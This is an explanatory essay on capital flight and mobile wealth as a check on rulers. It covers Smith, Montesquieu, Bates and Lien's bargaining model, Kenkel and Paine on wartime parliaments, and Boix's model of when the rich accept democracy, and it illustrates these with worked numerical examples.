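# Capital flight and mobile wealth as a restraint on governments

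## What does it mean for wealth to leave, and which wealth can?

Capital flight occurs when owners move large amounts of wealth out of a country because they fear taxation, seizure, devaluation or disorder. Governments usually consider it harmful. There is also an old argument that the threat alone does some good, because a ruler whose subjects can take their wealth elsewhere has to be careful how much to demand.

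Suppose a ruler demands that a landowner and a merchant each hand over a fifth of their yearly income. The landowner can plead or rebel, but cannot move the estate or hide its size. The merchant can send money to a partner in another port before the collector arrives, and follow it if necessary.

In eighteenth-century England, Parliament meant its land tax to fall equally on land and on "stock", meaning capital such as money lent at interest. At times the rate was four shillings in the pound, or a fifth. In Book V of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith reckoned that assessors rated most land at less than half its real value and most stock at perhaps a fiftieth. The gap arose partly because each district kept paying by its original assessment as its wealth grew. But Smith also thought governments had little choice. He argued that nobody can hide or move land, while the owner of stock,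 whom he called "a citizen of the world", would leave rather than submit to the inquiries needed to tax it accurately.

The general claim is that the power to leave limits what a ruler takes. Leaving, usually called exit, means moving wealth or oneself out of a government's reach instead of obeying or protesting. Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and the State* (1978) traces the idea to the seventeenth century, when James Harrington defended a theory of politics that considered only landed property. Harrington wrote that land is "ty'd to the Perch", while money is "the swiftest of flight". A century later, Montesquieu welcomed the mobility of money. The bill of exchange, a written order to pay a sum in another place, had given traders a kind of wealth that no ruler could see or seize, and he thought it had compelled rulers to govern more wisely than they intended.

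Modern theorists have been more exact about who gains. Bates and Lien (1985) argued in *A note on taxation, development, and representative government* that governments in need of revenue may bargain with the people they tax, and that citizens with more mobile assets may get better terms. Boix (2001), in *Democracy and inequality*, held that owners of mobile capital have less reason to block democracy, because voters who fear driving capital away will keep taxes down. Acemoglu and Robinson (2005), in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, argued that elites concede democracy when citizens threaten revolt, repression costs too much and nobody believes a mere promise. They expected more resistance from elites whose wealth is easy to tax, as land is.

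### Four ways of leaving

The phrase "wealth left the country" covers at least four different events, and each hurts a government in a different place.

An owner can move and leave the property behind. David Hume complained of holders of the English public debt who could "enjoy their revenue in any part of the globe". A landlord can settle abroad too, but the farm stays and the government can go on taxing the rent. It loses the tax it used to collect on the landlord's other income and spending, and perhaps a later inheritance tax. How readily people move to avoid such taxes is uncertain. Brulhart and Parchet (2014) studied four decades of data on Swiss cantons and found no statistically significant relationship between bequest tax rates and the number of well-off elderly taxpayers. Moving between cantons is easy, so Switzerland ought to be a good place to find tax migration. But the result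 does not rule out a small effect, and fear of confiscation may well move people who would not move to avoid a bequest tax.

The asset can move, with or without its owner. This possibility worried Adam Smith because capital employs labor and cultivates land. When capital leaves, wages and rents fall, so the government also collects less from the people who stay. If the asset is money, the outflow can also drain the banks and the country's foreign currency reserves, sometimes within days.

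Legal title to an asset can move abroad while the asset stays where it is. Suppose the owner of a brewery sells it to a holding company she has set up abroad. The brewery makes the same beer with the same workers, so a government that cares mainly about employment has little to worry about. The government may lose tax on the profits if the brewery now pays interest or fees to its foreign parent, and it may lose track of who the owner is. Seizing the brewery would also now injure a foreign company, which a treaty or another government might protect. But the police can still take the building. Moving title restrains governments that worry about lawsuits and foreign creditors, but probably not others.

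Owners can also stop investing without moving anything they already own. Boix assumed that as taxes rise, owners consume more of their capital and invest less of it, and Hirschman counted banks that refuse to renew a country's loans among the modern forms of exit. Withheld investment is a slow threat because existing wells and looms keep up this year's revenue, and a ruler who expects to be gone in two years may not care about later losses. But the threat also extends to assets that cannot move, such as an oil field, because owners can decline to drill the next well.

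Smith noticed that withholding also changes who pays a tax. Traders facing a special tax bring fewer goods to market, so the price rises and their customers bear the cost. A farmer cannot hold back his stock because he needs it to work the land, so he offers less rent when the lease is renewed, and the landlord bears the tax.

Figures on money crossing a border include deposits sent abroad but miss investment that never happened. They may even record the brewery's change of title as foreign investment coming in.

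### Which assets can go

Asset specificity, or σ, is the share of an asset's earning power that its owner loses by moving it abroad. It runs from 0 for a fully mobile asset to 1 for a fully fixed one. A machine that earns 100 a year at home and would earn 70 abroad has a σ of 0.3. If the other country charges no tax and shipping is free, the owner earns more by leaving once the home tax passes 30 percent, so σ is also the highest tax rate at which the owner stays. A foreign tax of 20 percent would cut the 70 to 56 and raise that highest rate to 44 percent.

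Boix used the term a little more loosely, for the cost of shifting capital from its present use to another. An asset can fit one meaning and not the other. A printing press, for example, can only print, but it prints as well in Lyon as in Geneva.

| Asset | Place on the scale | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Farmland | 1 | Nobody can move it, and its extent is in plain view. |
| Oil field | 1, or just below | The oil lies where it lies. Rigs and engineers can go elsewhere. |
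| Factory | Upper middle | Machines can travel at some cost. The building, the trained workforce and nearby suppliers stay behind. |
| Skill | Anywhere from low to middling | It travels with the person, but licenses, language and local clients may not. A programmer loses little and a trial lawyer a great deal. |
| Bank deposit | Near 0 | The same money earns roughly the same interest in another country, as long as the bank will release it. |
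| Share in a company | Near 0 for the holder | The holder can sell in minutes and reinvest abroad. The company's plant does not move. |

This ordering comes from reasoning about each asset, not from measurement, though it agrees with Boix's. He put plantations and mines at the fixed end, treated manufacturing and human capital as more mobile, and described economic development as largely a shift from fixed to more mobile assets. Computing power has no obvious place in the table because it consists partly of buildings and partly of portable chips.

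A single shareholder can get out easily, but only by finding a buyer. If everyone expects a heavy tax on the company, the buyer will offer a price that already allows for it, so the shareholder still bears the loss after leaving. Deposits have a similar problem, since a bank can pay out any one customer but not all of them in the same week. A low σ therefore describes what a single owner can do when the others aren't trying to leave too.

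What happens to the wealth left behind also matters. *Political transition in a small open economy* (Bedasso, 2014), a study of the end of apartheid in South Africa, models an elite whose wealth has a mobile share, which leaves permanently with its owners, and an immobile share, which the poor majority then takes over. If the immobile share is large, the majority has little reason to lower taxes to keep the owners in the country, because it gains enough from what they would leave behind. For example, a factory may be worth little once its owner has stripped it, while a mine may produce as before under new management. Both might have a σ of 0.8, but the government would want the factory's owner to stay and might prefer that the mine's owner leave.

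σ does not measure concealment. Smith gave secrecy and removal as two distinct reasons why capital is hard to tax, and a merchant with a well-hidden fortune has no need to send it anywhere. A government can still sometimes collect tax on wealth it cannot see. In Hamburg, by Smith's account, each inhabitant swore an oath and put a quarter of one percent of everything he owned into the public coffer, without stating the total or facing inspection. People generally believed that their neighbors paid honestly, though the rate was very low and Smith thought such trust was possible only in a small republic.

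### Seizing and taxing

Expropriation is when a government takes property without full compensation. Redistribution is when it taxes some people to pay for transfers or services to others. The two can be hard to distinguish when taxes are very high, and Boix wrote of taxes on land and natural resources reaching "quasi-expropriatory" proportions. Still, an argument that exit restrains one does not necessarily show that it restrains the other.

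Timing is one reason. A legislature debates a tax, announces the rate and collects it every year, so owners have plenty of time to compare countries. A seizure works best without warning. If a government freezes the banks on a Friday evening, it catches deposits that would have been gone by Monday, and even a σ near 0 doesn't help the depositors that weekend. Mobility could therefore hold down taxes but fail to prevent a surprise seizure. The reverse is also possible. A ruler might give up arbitrary seizures, because each one frightens every owner who hears of it, but keep levying a substantial tax that owners tolerate because it pays for courts and roads.

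Whether this restraint is desirable also depends on what the government is doing. Montesquieu was thinking of sudden and arbitrary acts by the sovereign. Hirschman pointed out that by the 1970s capital often fled from governments that were planning to tax excessive privileges or spread the gains from growth more evenly. Someone can accept Montesquieu's argument in full without agreeing that rich families should be able to block such policies by moving their money.

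Boix's model is about taxation and sets expropriation aside in a footnote. He reasoned that incomes shrink as taxes rise, which gives the poor a reason not to take everything. He allowed that expropriation can occur where incomes do not respond to taxes, or where the poor ignore the response. This exception deserves more than a footnote, because incomes respond least in economies that depend on land and minerals, where owners have the most to fear.

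### Promises and votes

A credible commitment is a promise that others believe because breaking it would be impossible or would hurt whoever made it. Rulers have trouble making them. A king who needs money for a war can promise merchants low taxes afterwards, but once the war is over he has no reason to keep his word, and the merchants know this when he asks. Acemoglu and Robinson built their account of democracy on the same problem. Elites who face riots can offer redistribution, but if they stay in power they can take it back once the danger passes. Giving people the vote is harder to undo. The ability to leave can also make a promise more credible. If the merchants can leave next year as easily as this year, the king would lose their taxes by breaking his promise, so they have some reason to trust it. A landowner has no such assurance, and neither does a merchant who has since put the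 money into a dockyard. An owner who can leave at any time will also find it hard to make a credible promise to stay.

The median voter is the one in the middle when voters line up by the tax rate they prefer. In simple models of majority rule, that voter's choice wins because a majority prefers it to any higher or lower rate. Boix used a standard version in which everyone pays the same share of income and gets back an equal slice of the proceeds, so anyone with a below-average income gains. If five people have incomes of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 150, the average is 50 and the middle voter has 30, so a 20 percent tax costs her 6 and brings her 10. She would still want a rate well below 100 percent, because at that rate nobody would bother to work or invest. If the richest person would accept a 10 percent tax but leave at 20 percent, the higher rate would reduce the average income to 25, and the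 middle voter would pay 6 and get only 5. At 10 percent everyone stays and she pays 3 and gets 5, so she votes for that rate.

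## Why would a ruler bargain with owners who can leave?

Montesquieu thought rulers grew more moderate because extortion stopped being profitable. In Book XXI of *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), he described medieval kings who got money from Jewish merchants by imprisoning and torturing them. Under King John of England, one man had a tooth pulled each day for seven days and paid ten thousand marks on the eighth. Montesquieu believed that Jewish merchants responded by inventing the bill of exchange, but this is a legend. Italian merchants developed the bill in the late Middle Ages. In his account, kings who would gladly have expelled the merchants did not want to lose the money that could now leave with them.

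A bill doesn't protect its holder, though, because a king can still torture a merchant until he signs it over. Bills restrain the king only if the merchant is also out of reach, or if other merchants hear what happened and stay away. Montesquieu expected them to stay away, writing that commerce "flies from the places where it is oppressed".

Hirschman revived discussion of these passages in *The Passions and the Interests* (1977), a history of the political arguments for capitalism before its triumph. He was struck that Montesquieu's argument did not require kings to become better people. Céline Spector, a philosopher who has written on Montesquieu's idea of commerce, also reads him as saying that self-interest checks the prince where reason and virtue fail to. But she points out that Montesquieu thought commerce could only keep a moderate state from turning despotic, not make a despotic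 state moderate. His example was Russia. In *Of Laws in Relation to the Use of Money*, the next book of the same work, he reported that the empress had expelled Jews for sending abroad the property of people banished to Siberia. Russians could neither leave nor send their goods out without permission, so the country's laws were incompatible with a trade in bills of exchange.

James Steuart, in *An Inquiry into the Principles of Political Oeconomy* (1767), was more hopeful. He was a Jacobite, a supporter of the exiled Stuart dynasty, and began the book in exile. Gallagher (2025), in *The Jacobite Groundwork of James Steuart's Political Economy*, traces the book's political principles partly to debates about absolute monarchy. Steuart claimed that even a prince with absolute power in law loses much of it in practice once he establishes a modern trading economy, which Steuart called "the most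 effectual bridle ever was invented against the folly of despotism". One reason was that private wealth becomes hard for the prince to seize, but Steuart put more weight on the economy's complexity. He compared the prince's old authority to a wedge, which can split wood or stone, and his new authority to a watch, which breaks if anyone handles it roughly. On this view, a king who wrecks his merchants' credit loses revenue even if every one of them stays. Hirschman noticed that the economy's delicacy could also be a reason to keep the people from interfering with it.

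Smith also saw that a tax that drove capital away would reduce the sovereign's revenue. He did not conclude that this would make sovereigns govern well, and Hirschman thought Smith made the case for commerce mainly economic. But a theory of bargaining can start from the point about revenue alone.

### Bates and Lien's ruler

None of these writers worked out how much a ruler would concede, or to whom. Bates and Lien addressed both questions with standard economics. In their model, a ruler who wants revenue can tax several sectors, which differ in how much the tax base (the wealth or trade a collector can find) shrinks when the rate rises. An estate stays put however high the tax, but a cargo of wool may go to another port or be smuggled ashore at night. A ruler who cares only about money will therefore tax the estate heavily and the cargo lightly.

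The ruler also controls things that owners care about, such as whether to go to war, which sea lanes to patrol and who judges commercial disputes. If he gives the merchants the policy they want, more of them will land their cargo openly and pay tax. Giving landowners the policy they want brings in no extra revenue, because their land was already taxed, so he defers to the merchants.

In simplified notation that is not Bates and Lien's own, let *t* be the tax rate on mobile wealth, *p* the degree to which policy suits its owners, and *B*(*t*, *p*) the mobile wealth that stays within the ruler's reach. The ruler collects *t* × *B*(*t*, *p*). At a given tax rate, a small concession raises his revenue by *t* × ∂*B*/∂*p*, which is the tax rate times the extra wealth that the concession keeps in the country. For land, ∂*B*/∂*p* is zero. The ruler keeps conceding until he would dislike the next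 concession more than he would value the revenue it brings in.

Suppose land yields the ruler 60 whatever he concedes, and the mobile base is 100(1 − 2*t*), where *t* is the tax rate. The base is 100 with no tax and zero at a rate of 50 percent. Revenue from it is 100*t*(1 − 2*t*), which is highest at *t* = 0.25, where half the base has gone and the ruler collects 12.5. Now suppose he gives the mobile owners a voice in policy, and this halves their response to taxation, so that the base becomes 100(1 − *t*). Revenue is now highest at *t* = 0.5, where he collects 25. His total income rises from 72.5 to 85, so the concession is worth up to 12.5 to him.

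The mobile owners get a voice in policy, although they supplied 12.5 of the ruler's 72.5 before the concession and the landowners, who supplied the other 60, get no say. The mobile owners' taxes may not fall. If the ruler sets the rate that brings in the most revenue, their rate doubles to 50 percent, and they may wonder whether the voice was worth it. But he would collect more than before at any rate from about 15 percent upwards (12.75 at 15 percent), so a deal could give them both a voice and a tax cut. The revenue figures alone don't determine where between 15 and 50 percent the two sides would settle.

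The ability to leave gives owners influence only if they would stay on the right terms. If the merchants were going to leave whatever the ruler did, ∂*B*/∂*p* would be zero for them, as it is for the landowners, and he would have no more reason to please one group than the other.

Bates and Lien said Marxist writers had developed their themes most clearly. Marxists had long argued that governments serve capital even when capitalists hold no office. In Bates and Lien's model, governments do this without any conspiracy, simply because they need revenue and some taxpayers are harder to tax than others. They applied the model to city governments and developing countries as well as to European kings, and thought it helped explain the limits of democracy as well as its origins.

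The illustration's weakest assumption is that the king gets a fixed 60 from land. Landowners could not move their estates, but in medieval times they could raise an army, as King John's barons did in 1215. A king who ignored them risked civil war and the loss of that revenue.

### What happened in the parliaments

The rise of parliaments in Western Europe is the obvious place to test Bates and Lien's model, but the test isn't fully independent because they built the model with that history in mind.

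A ruler's need for money is a plausible reason to bargain. Kenkel and Paine (2023), in *A Theory of External Wars and European Parliaments*, point out that early medieval kings could live off their own lands and fight with knights who owed them service. By the thirteenth century, kings were hiring more of their soldiers. King John taxed more than his predecessor Richard I to pay for extra troops, and over the following century English kings far more often requested funds from the council that grew into Parliament.

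Some evidence also supports the idea that movable wealth brings power. Charles Tilly, in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), contrasted regions rich in commerce with regions where rulers lived off the peasantry. Councils of merchants ran the Italian city-states, while in Russia the state and the landed nobility took heavily from peasants who could not leave. The Italian merchants are an odd example of a bargain, though, because they governed themselves and had no king to bargain with.

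Boucoyannis (2015), in *No Taxation of Elites, No Representation*, disputes the bargaining account of England, the case most people think of, and argues that English kings built Parliament from a position of strength. Magnates attended because they held land from the Crown, and they faced penalties if they stayed away without a royal excuse. No noble had a right to attend until the seventeenth century. The king also ordered towns and counties to send representatives with full power to bind the people at home, which made taxes hard to dispute afterwards. Communities had to pay for this themselves, and a knight's daily allowance for attending could be double the wage for military service.

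Merchants played a minor part in this history. For most of the thirteenth century the king dealt with the nobility. He summoned the towns regularly only from the 1290s, and their representatives assented to what others had already agreed. Boucoyannis argues that in a poor agrarian society the holders of mobile capital had neither the most wealth nor the most power to resist. Parliament became effective because the Crown could tax the great landowners, which gave them a reason to attend and organize. Assemblies declined where nobles escaped taxation, as in much of continental Europe.

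I find this convincing as an account of how Parliament began.

This is strong evidence that the English Parliament did not originate in bargaining with mobile owners. It is weaker evidence about what came later, and Boucoyannis allows that bargaining may have mattered once an assembly existed and taxes were coming in. In Bates and Lien's model, a ruler grants representation because he expects to collect more tax. This weakens one of Boucoyannis's objections, which is that people with representation paid more tax per head than people without it, a paradox for the bargaining account.

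In *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), the best-known study of the later period, Douglass North and Barry Weingast asked why lenders came to trust the English government after the revolution of 1688, when Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary. The Stuart kings had forced subjects to lend, sold monopolies and dismissed inconvenient judges, and in 1672 Charles II suspended payments to his bankers. After 1688 the Crown needed Parliament's consent to raise money, Parliament monitored how the Crown spent it, and judges soon gained protection from dismissal. North and Weingast argued that these changes made the government's promises credible. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, and the interest rate on long-term government loans fell from 14 percent in the early 1690s to 3 percent in the 1730s.

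A lender who can send his money to Amsterdam instead has some of the leverage of an owner who can leave, but only until he lends. After that he has to hope for repayment, and a king who never expects to borrow again has little reason to repay him. William III had a reason, because he was fighting an expensive war and would need to borrow again the next year. This fits Bates and Lien's model. But the Parliament that reassured the lenders consisted largely of landowners, who agreed to tax their own land to help pay for the war. The model doesn't account for owners of fixed wealth guaranteeing promises made to owners of mobile wealth.

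The fall in interest rates is also weaker evidence than it looks. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt*, found that British borrowing costs stayed high and unstable for decades after 1688 and moved with wars and political upheavals, so if the new constitution reassured lenders, it did so slowly.

The simple version of the theory fits the continental record less well. Between 1500 and 1789 trade grew and kings needed more money than ever. Spain's wars, for example, cost 4.5 times as much a year in the 1590s as in the 1540s. Under the theory, assemblies should have gained power, but most lost it. Kenkel and Paine cite a study by Cox, Dincecco and Onorato of 103 territories where, in 1500, parliaments controlled taxation and kings controlled spending. By 1789, 39 percent still had that arrangement, 9 percent had moved to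 parliamentary control of both, and in the other 52 percent the Crown controlled both.

### When the ruler needs an army

In Kenkel and Paine's explanation, war makes a ruler more eager to trade power for money, as others had assumed, but it also changes what happens to owners who refuse to pay.

In one model, a ruler and a wealthy elite face a possible invasion. The ruler decides whether to accept a parliament and then asks for a tax to pay for defense. A parliament costs him part of his wealth, and with some probability it forces him to spend the tax as he promised. Without one, he can pocket the money. If the elite are landowners, they can refuse to pay, but their land remains exposed to the invader. If they are merchants, they can leave, which costs them part of their wealth but keeps the rest safe whoever wins the war.

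Let θ be the strength of the threat and Δ the strength the tax adds to the defense. The country survives with probability 1/(1 + θ) if nobody funds the defense, and (1 + Δ)/(1 + Δ + θ) if the ruler spends the tax on it. A parliament emerges only when the ruler prefers having a parliament and the money to having neither, and the elite would pay a ruler constrained by parliament but refuse one who isn't.

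The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from Kenkel and Paine. The ruler owns 20, the elite owns 100, the tax is 10 and Δ is 1. A merchant who leaves keeps 60 percent of his wealth. A parliament always forces the ruler to spend the tax on defense, and for now it costs him nothing. A successful invader takes everything still in the country. The table shows how much each side can expect to end up with.

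| | Moderate threat (θ = 0.5) | Severe threat (θ = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of survival without the tax | 67% | 20% |
| Chance of survival if the tax funds defense | 80% | 33% |
| Ruler pockets the tax | 20 | 6 |
| Ruler spends the tax on defense | 16 | 6.7 |
| Landowner refuses to pay | 66.7 | 20 |
| Landowner pays, ruler pockets the tax | 60 | 18 |
| Merchant leaves without paying | 60 | 60 |
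| Merchant pays, ruler pockets the tax, merchant then leaves | 54 | 54 |
| Landowner or merchant pays, ruler funds defense | 72 | 30 |

Under the moderate threat, a ruler without a parliament would pocket the tax, since he would get 20 by keeping it and 16 by spending it on defense. The landowner and the merchant both foresee this and refuse to pay. Either would pay if a parliament forced the ruler to fund the defense. The ruler can expect 16 with a parliament and the tax, against 13.3 with neither, so he would accept a parliament even if it cost him up to a sixth of his own wealth.

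Under the severe threat, neither owner makes a deal with the ruler. The ruler is now frightened enough to spend the money on defense without anyone forcing him. The landowner knows this and pays, because 30 is better than 20, so the ruler gets his army without conceding anything. The merchant leaves because 60 is better than 30, and offering him a parliament would not change his mind. Danger strengthens a merchant's threat to leave, but beyond some point the ruler can offer nothing that would make him stay.

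Kenkel and Paine use France during the Hundred Years' War as an example of landowners who paid taxes without getting a parliament. English armies occupied much of the country, and French elites mostly accepted heavy taxes to drive them out. In 1439 the Estates-General, the national assembly, agreed to a large tax to reform the army. Charles VII never called the assembly again, but he kept collecting the tax and used it to pay for a standing army.

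Kenkel and Paine's example of merchants who left is the Hanseatic League, the association of trading towns around the Baltic and North Seas. A merchant there might pass through many lordships on a single journey, and a German prince could protect him in only one of them, so paying that prince's taxes gave him little safety. The towns protected their trade together, cut off supplies to lords who gave them trouble, and won a war against Denmark in 1370. Kenkel and Paine count this as exit because the wealth escaped the princes' control. That stretches the word a good deal, since the merchants of Lübeck stayed in Lübeck and were independent partly because they could fight.

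Later parliaments faced a further problem, because a standing army can collect taxes as well as repel invaders. In 1653 the nobles of Brandenburg granted their ruler, Frederick William, six years of taxes in return for confirming their privileges. He used the money to strengthen his army. When war broke out nearby in 1655, the assembly refused to pay for a conflict it considered none of its business, and he sent soldiers to collect the taxes anyway. In England, where the sea made invasion less likely, Parliament could refuse the king money with less risk. Between 1625 and 1629, Charles I asked it five times to fund his wars and got money only twice.

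These cases illustrate the model better than they test it. Kenkel and Paine have no separate measure of how severe each threat was or how firmly each parliament bound its king, and it is not hard to fit a model with several such adjustable quantities to a handful of countries after the fact. They also accept that when threats are neither very weak nor very strong, a slightly greater threat could move the outcome in either direction. The model does show that more mobility need not mean a better bargain, even when the ruler is desperate for money.

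### Who is left out

The threat to leave doesn't work on a ruler who doesn't need the owners' money. James II came close to that position in the 1680s. Parliament had granted him customs and other ordinary taxes for life, and booming colonial trade made them yield far more than expected. He used the money to build an army of 40,000 without Parliament's approval. For a while, the merchants' trade made him less dependent on Parliament. A state that gets its revenue from oil or its own enterprises may have even less reason to bargain.

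The bargain also covers only people whose refusal would hurt the ruler, and they may agree to terms that burden everyone else. In early seventeenth-century Castile, the cities represented in the Cortes, the kingdom's parliament, granted the king a new tax called the *millones*. Their elites insisted on administering the tax themselves, did not pay it, and profited from collecting it corruptly. The nobles of Brandenburg, whose power rested on land, made a similar deal in 1653. They kept their tax exemption and gained firmer control over their peasants, while other people paid the money granted to the ruler.

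A peasant who can neither leave nor hide his harvest has nothing to bargain with. Bates and Lien can explain why a king might listen to merchants, but not why merchants or landowners would agree to let that peasant vote on their taxes. Boix set out to answer that second question.

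## Why would owners who can leave accept democracy?

In a democracy, a poor majority can vote to tax the rich. A rich minority in power can prevent this by refusing to hold elections, but then it has to pay for soldiers, police and informers. In Boix's model, from *Democracy and Redistribution* (2003), the rich accept democracy when they expect to lose less in taxes than they would spend on repression.

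### The choice facing the rich

People in the model differ only in how much capital they own. Capital *k* earns *k* a year at home and *k*(1 − σ) abroad. The rich move first and either repress the poor or hold elections. Repression costs each rich person ρ and keeps taxes at zero. If the rich hold elections, the median voter, who is poor, chooses a tax rate τ that everyone pays, and the government divides the revenue equally. Owners can then move their capital abroad.

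To allow for the work and investment that taxes discourage, suppose a tax of τ wastes τ²/2 per person, and measure capital so that the average person has 1. Someone with capital *k* then ends up with:

(1 − τ)*k* + τ − τ²/2

The median voter owns capital *k_p*, measured as a share of the average. For each small increase in the tax rate τ, she pays *k_p* per unit of the increase and gets back 1 − τ, because τ is lost to extra waste. She gains from a higher tax until 1 − τ falls to *k_p*, so she wants a rate of 1 − *k_p*. If she owns 40 percent of the average, she wants a tax of 60 percent.

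Capital leaves once the tax rate τ exceeds σ, so the voter may not be able to set her preferred rate of 1 − *k_p*. She sets the tax at that rate or at σ, whichever is lower.

The numbers in the table are invented for illustration. The poor are 80 percent of the population and own 0.4 each, the rich are 20 percent and own 3.4 each, and repression costs each rich person 1.

| | Fixed wealth (σ = 1) | Mobile wealth (σ = 0.2) |
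|---|---|---|
| Tax under democracy | 60% | 20% |
| Rich person's income under democracy | 1.78 | 2.90 |
| Rich person's loss from democracy | 1.62 | 0.50 |
| Rich person's income under dictatorship | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| Poor person's income under democracy | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Poor person's income under dictatorship | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| What the rich choose | Repression | Democracy |

A rich person loses 2.4τ + τ²/2 to the tax, which equals 1 when the tax rate τ is about 39 percent. The rich therefore hold elections if σ is below about 0.39 and repress if σ is higher.

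When wealth is mobile, the poor get 0.50 instead of the 0.40 they would have under dictatorship, so they benefit from the rich being able to leave. They would get 0.58 if they could vote and the rich could not leave, but then the rich wouldn't let them vote. Mobility makes the rich willing to accept democracy, but it also limits how much voters can redistribute. If wealth were perfectly mobile, the tax would be zero and voting would bring the poor no money. They do best when σ is just under 0.39, where each of them gets about 0.56. Boix suggested in his 2001 paper that these two effects of mobility might explain why capital mobility, democracy and dissatisfaction with democracy had all been growing at the same time.

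### Equality, mobility and mobilization

Equality, like mobility, can lead the rich to accept democracy. If wealth is completely immobile but each poor person owns 0.53 instead of 0.4, with the rich owning correspondingly less, the median voter wants a tax of 47 percent. That tax costs each rich person just under 1, so the rich hold elections. Mobility can also make up for extreme inequality. If σ is 0.2 and the poor own nothing, each rich person loses only 0.82 to the tax and still prefers that to repression.

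Boix charted this in *The Roots of Democracy* (2006), an essay for the Hoover Institution, with inequality on one axis and asset immobility on the other. He expected democracy wherever either was low enough, and dictatorship elsewhere. He expected violence in the corner where both were high.

Mobilization, meaning how well the poor can organize and fight, raises the cost of repression, ρ. A government needs more soldiers to hold down people who have unions, parties or weapons. In the example with fixed wealth, the rich accept democracy once repression costs each of them more than 1.62.

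The rich could also accept democracy in return for a lower tax if they trusted the poor to keep it low. Suppose the poor promised to set the tax at 38 percent. Each rich person would lose 0.98, slightly less than the cost of repression, and each poor person would get 0.56 instead of 0.40. Both sides would gain, but the rich have no reason to believe the promise, because the poor would do better with a 60 percent tax once they had the vote. Mobile wealth solves this problem by preventing the poor from taxing at 60 percent.

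Boix also considered a solution that doesn't require anyone to leave. Lower taxes make the economy grow faster, so poor voters may gain in the long run by restraining themselves. Individual voters may not live to see the benefit, but unions and parties are likely to outlast their members and can discipline them. He therefore expected strong unions and moderate social democratic parties to make democracy easier for the rich to accept. He thought such organizations were decisive only when rich and poor were fairly evenly matched. If the poor are very weak, the rich will repress them whatever the poor promise, and if the poor are very strong, they'll get the vote without promising anything. He also doubted that the arrangement would work in farming societies, where growth is so slow that restraint brings little reward.

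In the 2001 paper, Boix added a middle class, so the rich could do more than rule alone or let everyone vote. They could also share a limited democracy with the middle class and still exclude the poor. The middle class always accepts, because it can then tax the rich without sharing the proceeds with the poor. Boix thought this closely resembled nineteenth-century Europe, where the bourgeoisie gained the vote decades before most workers did. On this account, workers get the vote only when they can fight seriously for it and have caught up with the middle class enough that excluding them is no longer worthwhile. So mobile wealth can make the rich less afraid of elections without bringing universal suffrage.

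For violence to break out, the poor must also decide that fighting is worth it. They rebel if what they would win, multiplied by their chance of winning, exceeds what they would lose by fighting. In the example, the rich own 0.68 per head of the whole population. If rebels seized all of it and divided it among the poor, each poor person would gain 0.85, which is more than twice what they own now and far more than the 0.18 they could gain by voting for a tax. Rebels can count on that wealth only if it is still there when they win, as a mine would be but money in a bank account probably would not. Boix (2008), in *Economic Roots of Civil Wars and Revolutions in the Contemporary World*, therefore predicted that civil wars and guerrilla campaigns would be most likely where wealth is both unequal and immobile. He added that rebels also need to be able to organize, and that a state in firm control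 of its territory can prevent a war that the distribution of wealth would otherwise make likely.

Boix thought a successful revolution could fix the problem by making everyone equal, but only if the asset works as well in small pieces. Rebels can divide an estate into family farms and lose little output, and the result might be a stable democracy of small farmers. Nobody can sensibly divide an oil field among a million households, so the new government will probably run it as a single enterprise. Its managers will come to treat it as their own, and a few people will again control the country's fixed wealth. Boix therefore expected left-wing dictatorships in such countries to decay into the kind of regime they had overthrown.

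### From land to skill

Richer countries are more often democratic than poor ones, and political scientists have explained this in many ways, including by education and the moderating influence of a middle class. Boix attributes it to changes that come with development rather than to income itself. In his account, wealth shifts from land to industry and skill as a country develops, which lowers σ. Schooling also spreads and wages become more equal, which lowers 1 − *k_p*. Both changes reduce the tax that the rich have to fear.

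Boix's argument helps explain why nineteenth-century Norway and Switzerland were democratic at incomes similar to those of many poor countries today. Their wealth was largely in land, which should have made democracy harder, but many families owned some of it. The argument could also explain why countries that grew rich on oil often remained dictatorships.

Skill is hard to seize, since a rebel army that captures a hospital doesn't capture the surgeons' training. It is also hard to accumulate without limit, because nobody can acquire a hundred people's medical training the way one family can own a hundred farms. A shift from land to skill should therefore tend to reduce inequality as well as σ.

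The case for industry is weaker. A steel mill or a railway is almost as hard to move as an estate, so early industrialization may not make wealth much more mobile, and it can make wealth less equal. In his essay for the Hoover Institution, Boix described how Massachusetts and Rhode Island kept or tightened rules that let only taxpayers vote while they were industrializing and acquiring a large urban working class. The rules excluded about a third of adult white men. Boix's theory can allow for economic growth without a wider franchise only because it includes inequality as well as mobility.

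Workers can leave too. Boix noted that many people emigrated from Denmark, Norway and Sweden to the United States in the late nineteenth century. This made labor scarcer and wages more equal at home, which he thought had probably made it easier for those countries to extend the vote peacefully a few decades later. With wages more equal, there was less demand for redistribution, whereas an exit by the rich would have limited how much governments could redistribute.

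Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found in the 1990s that development made existing democracies more stable but did not make dictatorships more likely to become democratic. One explanation is that a would-be dictator in a wealthy country gains less by taking all of the national income instead of a share, and the economy takes longer to recover from a fight for power. Boix and Stokes, in *Endogenous Democratization* (2003), objected that this reasoning depends heavily on which regime is in place at the start, because prosperity that makes a dictatorship less worth fighting for should also make an existing one less worth keeping. Their objection is a good reason to doubt the explanation, but it doesn't show that the finding was wrong.

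### Where the money goes

In Boix's account, the rich fear elections because the poor will receive the tax money. In practice officials may steal the money, or a government may spend it on universities that mostly serve the middle class.

Suppose that officials pocket half the revenue. For each unit of tax, a poor voter in the example now pays 0.4 and gets back 0.5, so she wants a tax of only 10 percent. This costs each rich person about 0.30, and the rich hold elections even if they cannot move any of their wealth. A corrupt democracy can therefore threaten the rich less than an honest one. But this works only if voters set the tax. If the corrupt officials set it, they will want a much higher rate, and the median voter's preference for a low tax will not protect the rich.

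The rich may also benefit from the public goods their taxes fund, which would make their loss from democracy smaller than their tax bill. A factory owner who pays for schools and roads, for example, gets workers who can read and a way to ship the product. Boix left public goods out of the 2008 version of the model for simplicity.

Voters also don't always divide by income. A poor voter may care more about religion or ethnicity and support a party led by rich members of her own group. Democracies tend to collect more tax than dictatorships, but they do not reliably have less inequality. This could be because the rich had little to fear in the first place, or because voters would have redistributed more if the rich had been unable to leave, as Boix would expect. The overall figures are consistent with both explanations.

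### Owners who want different things

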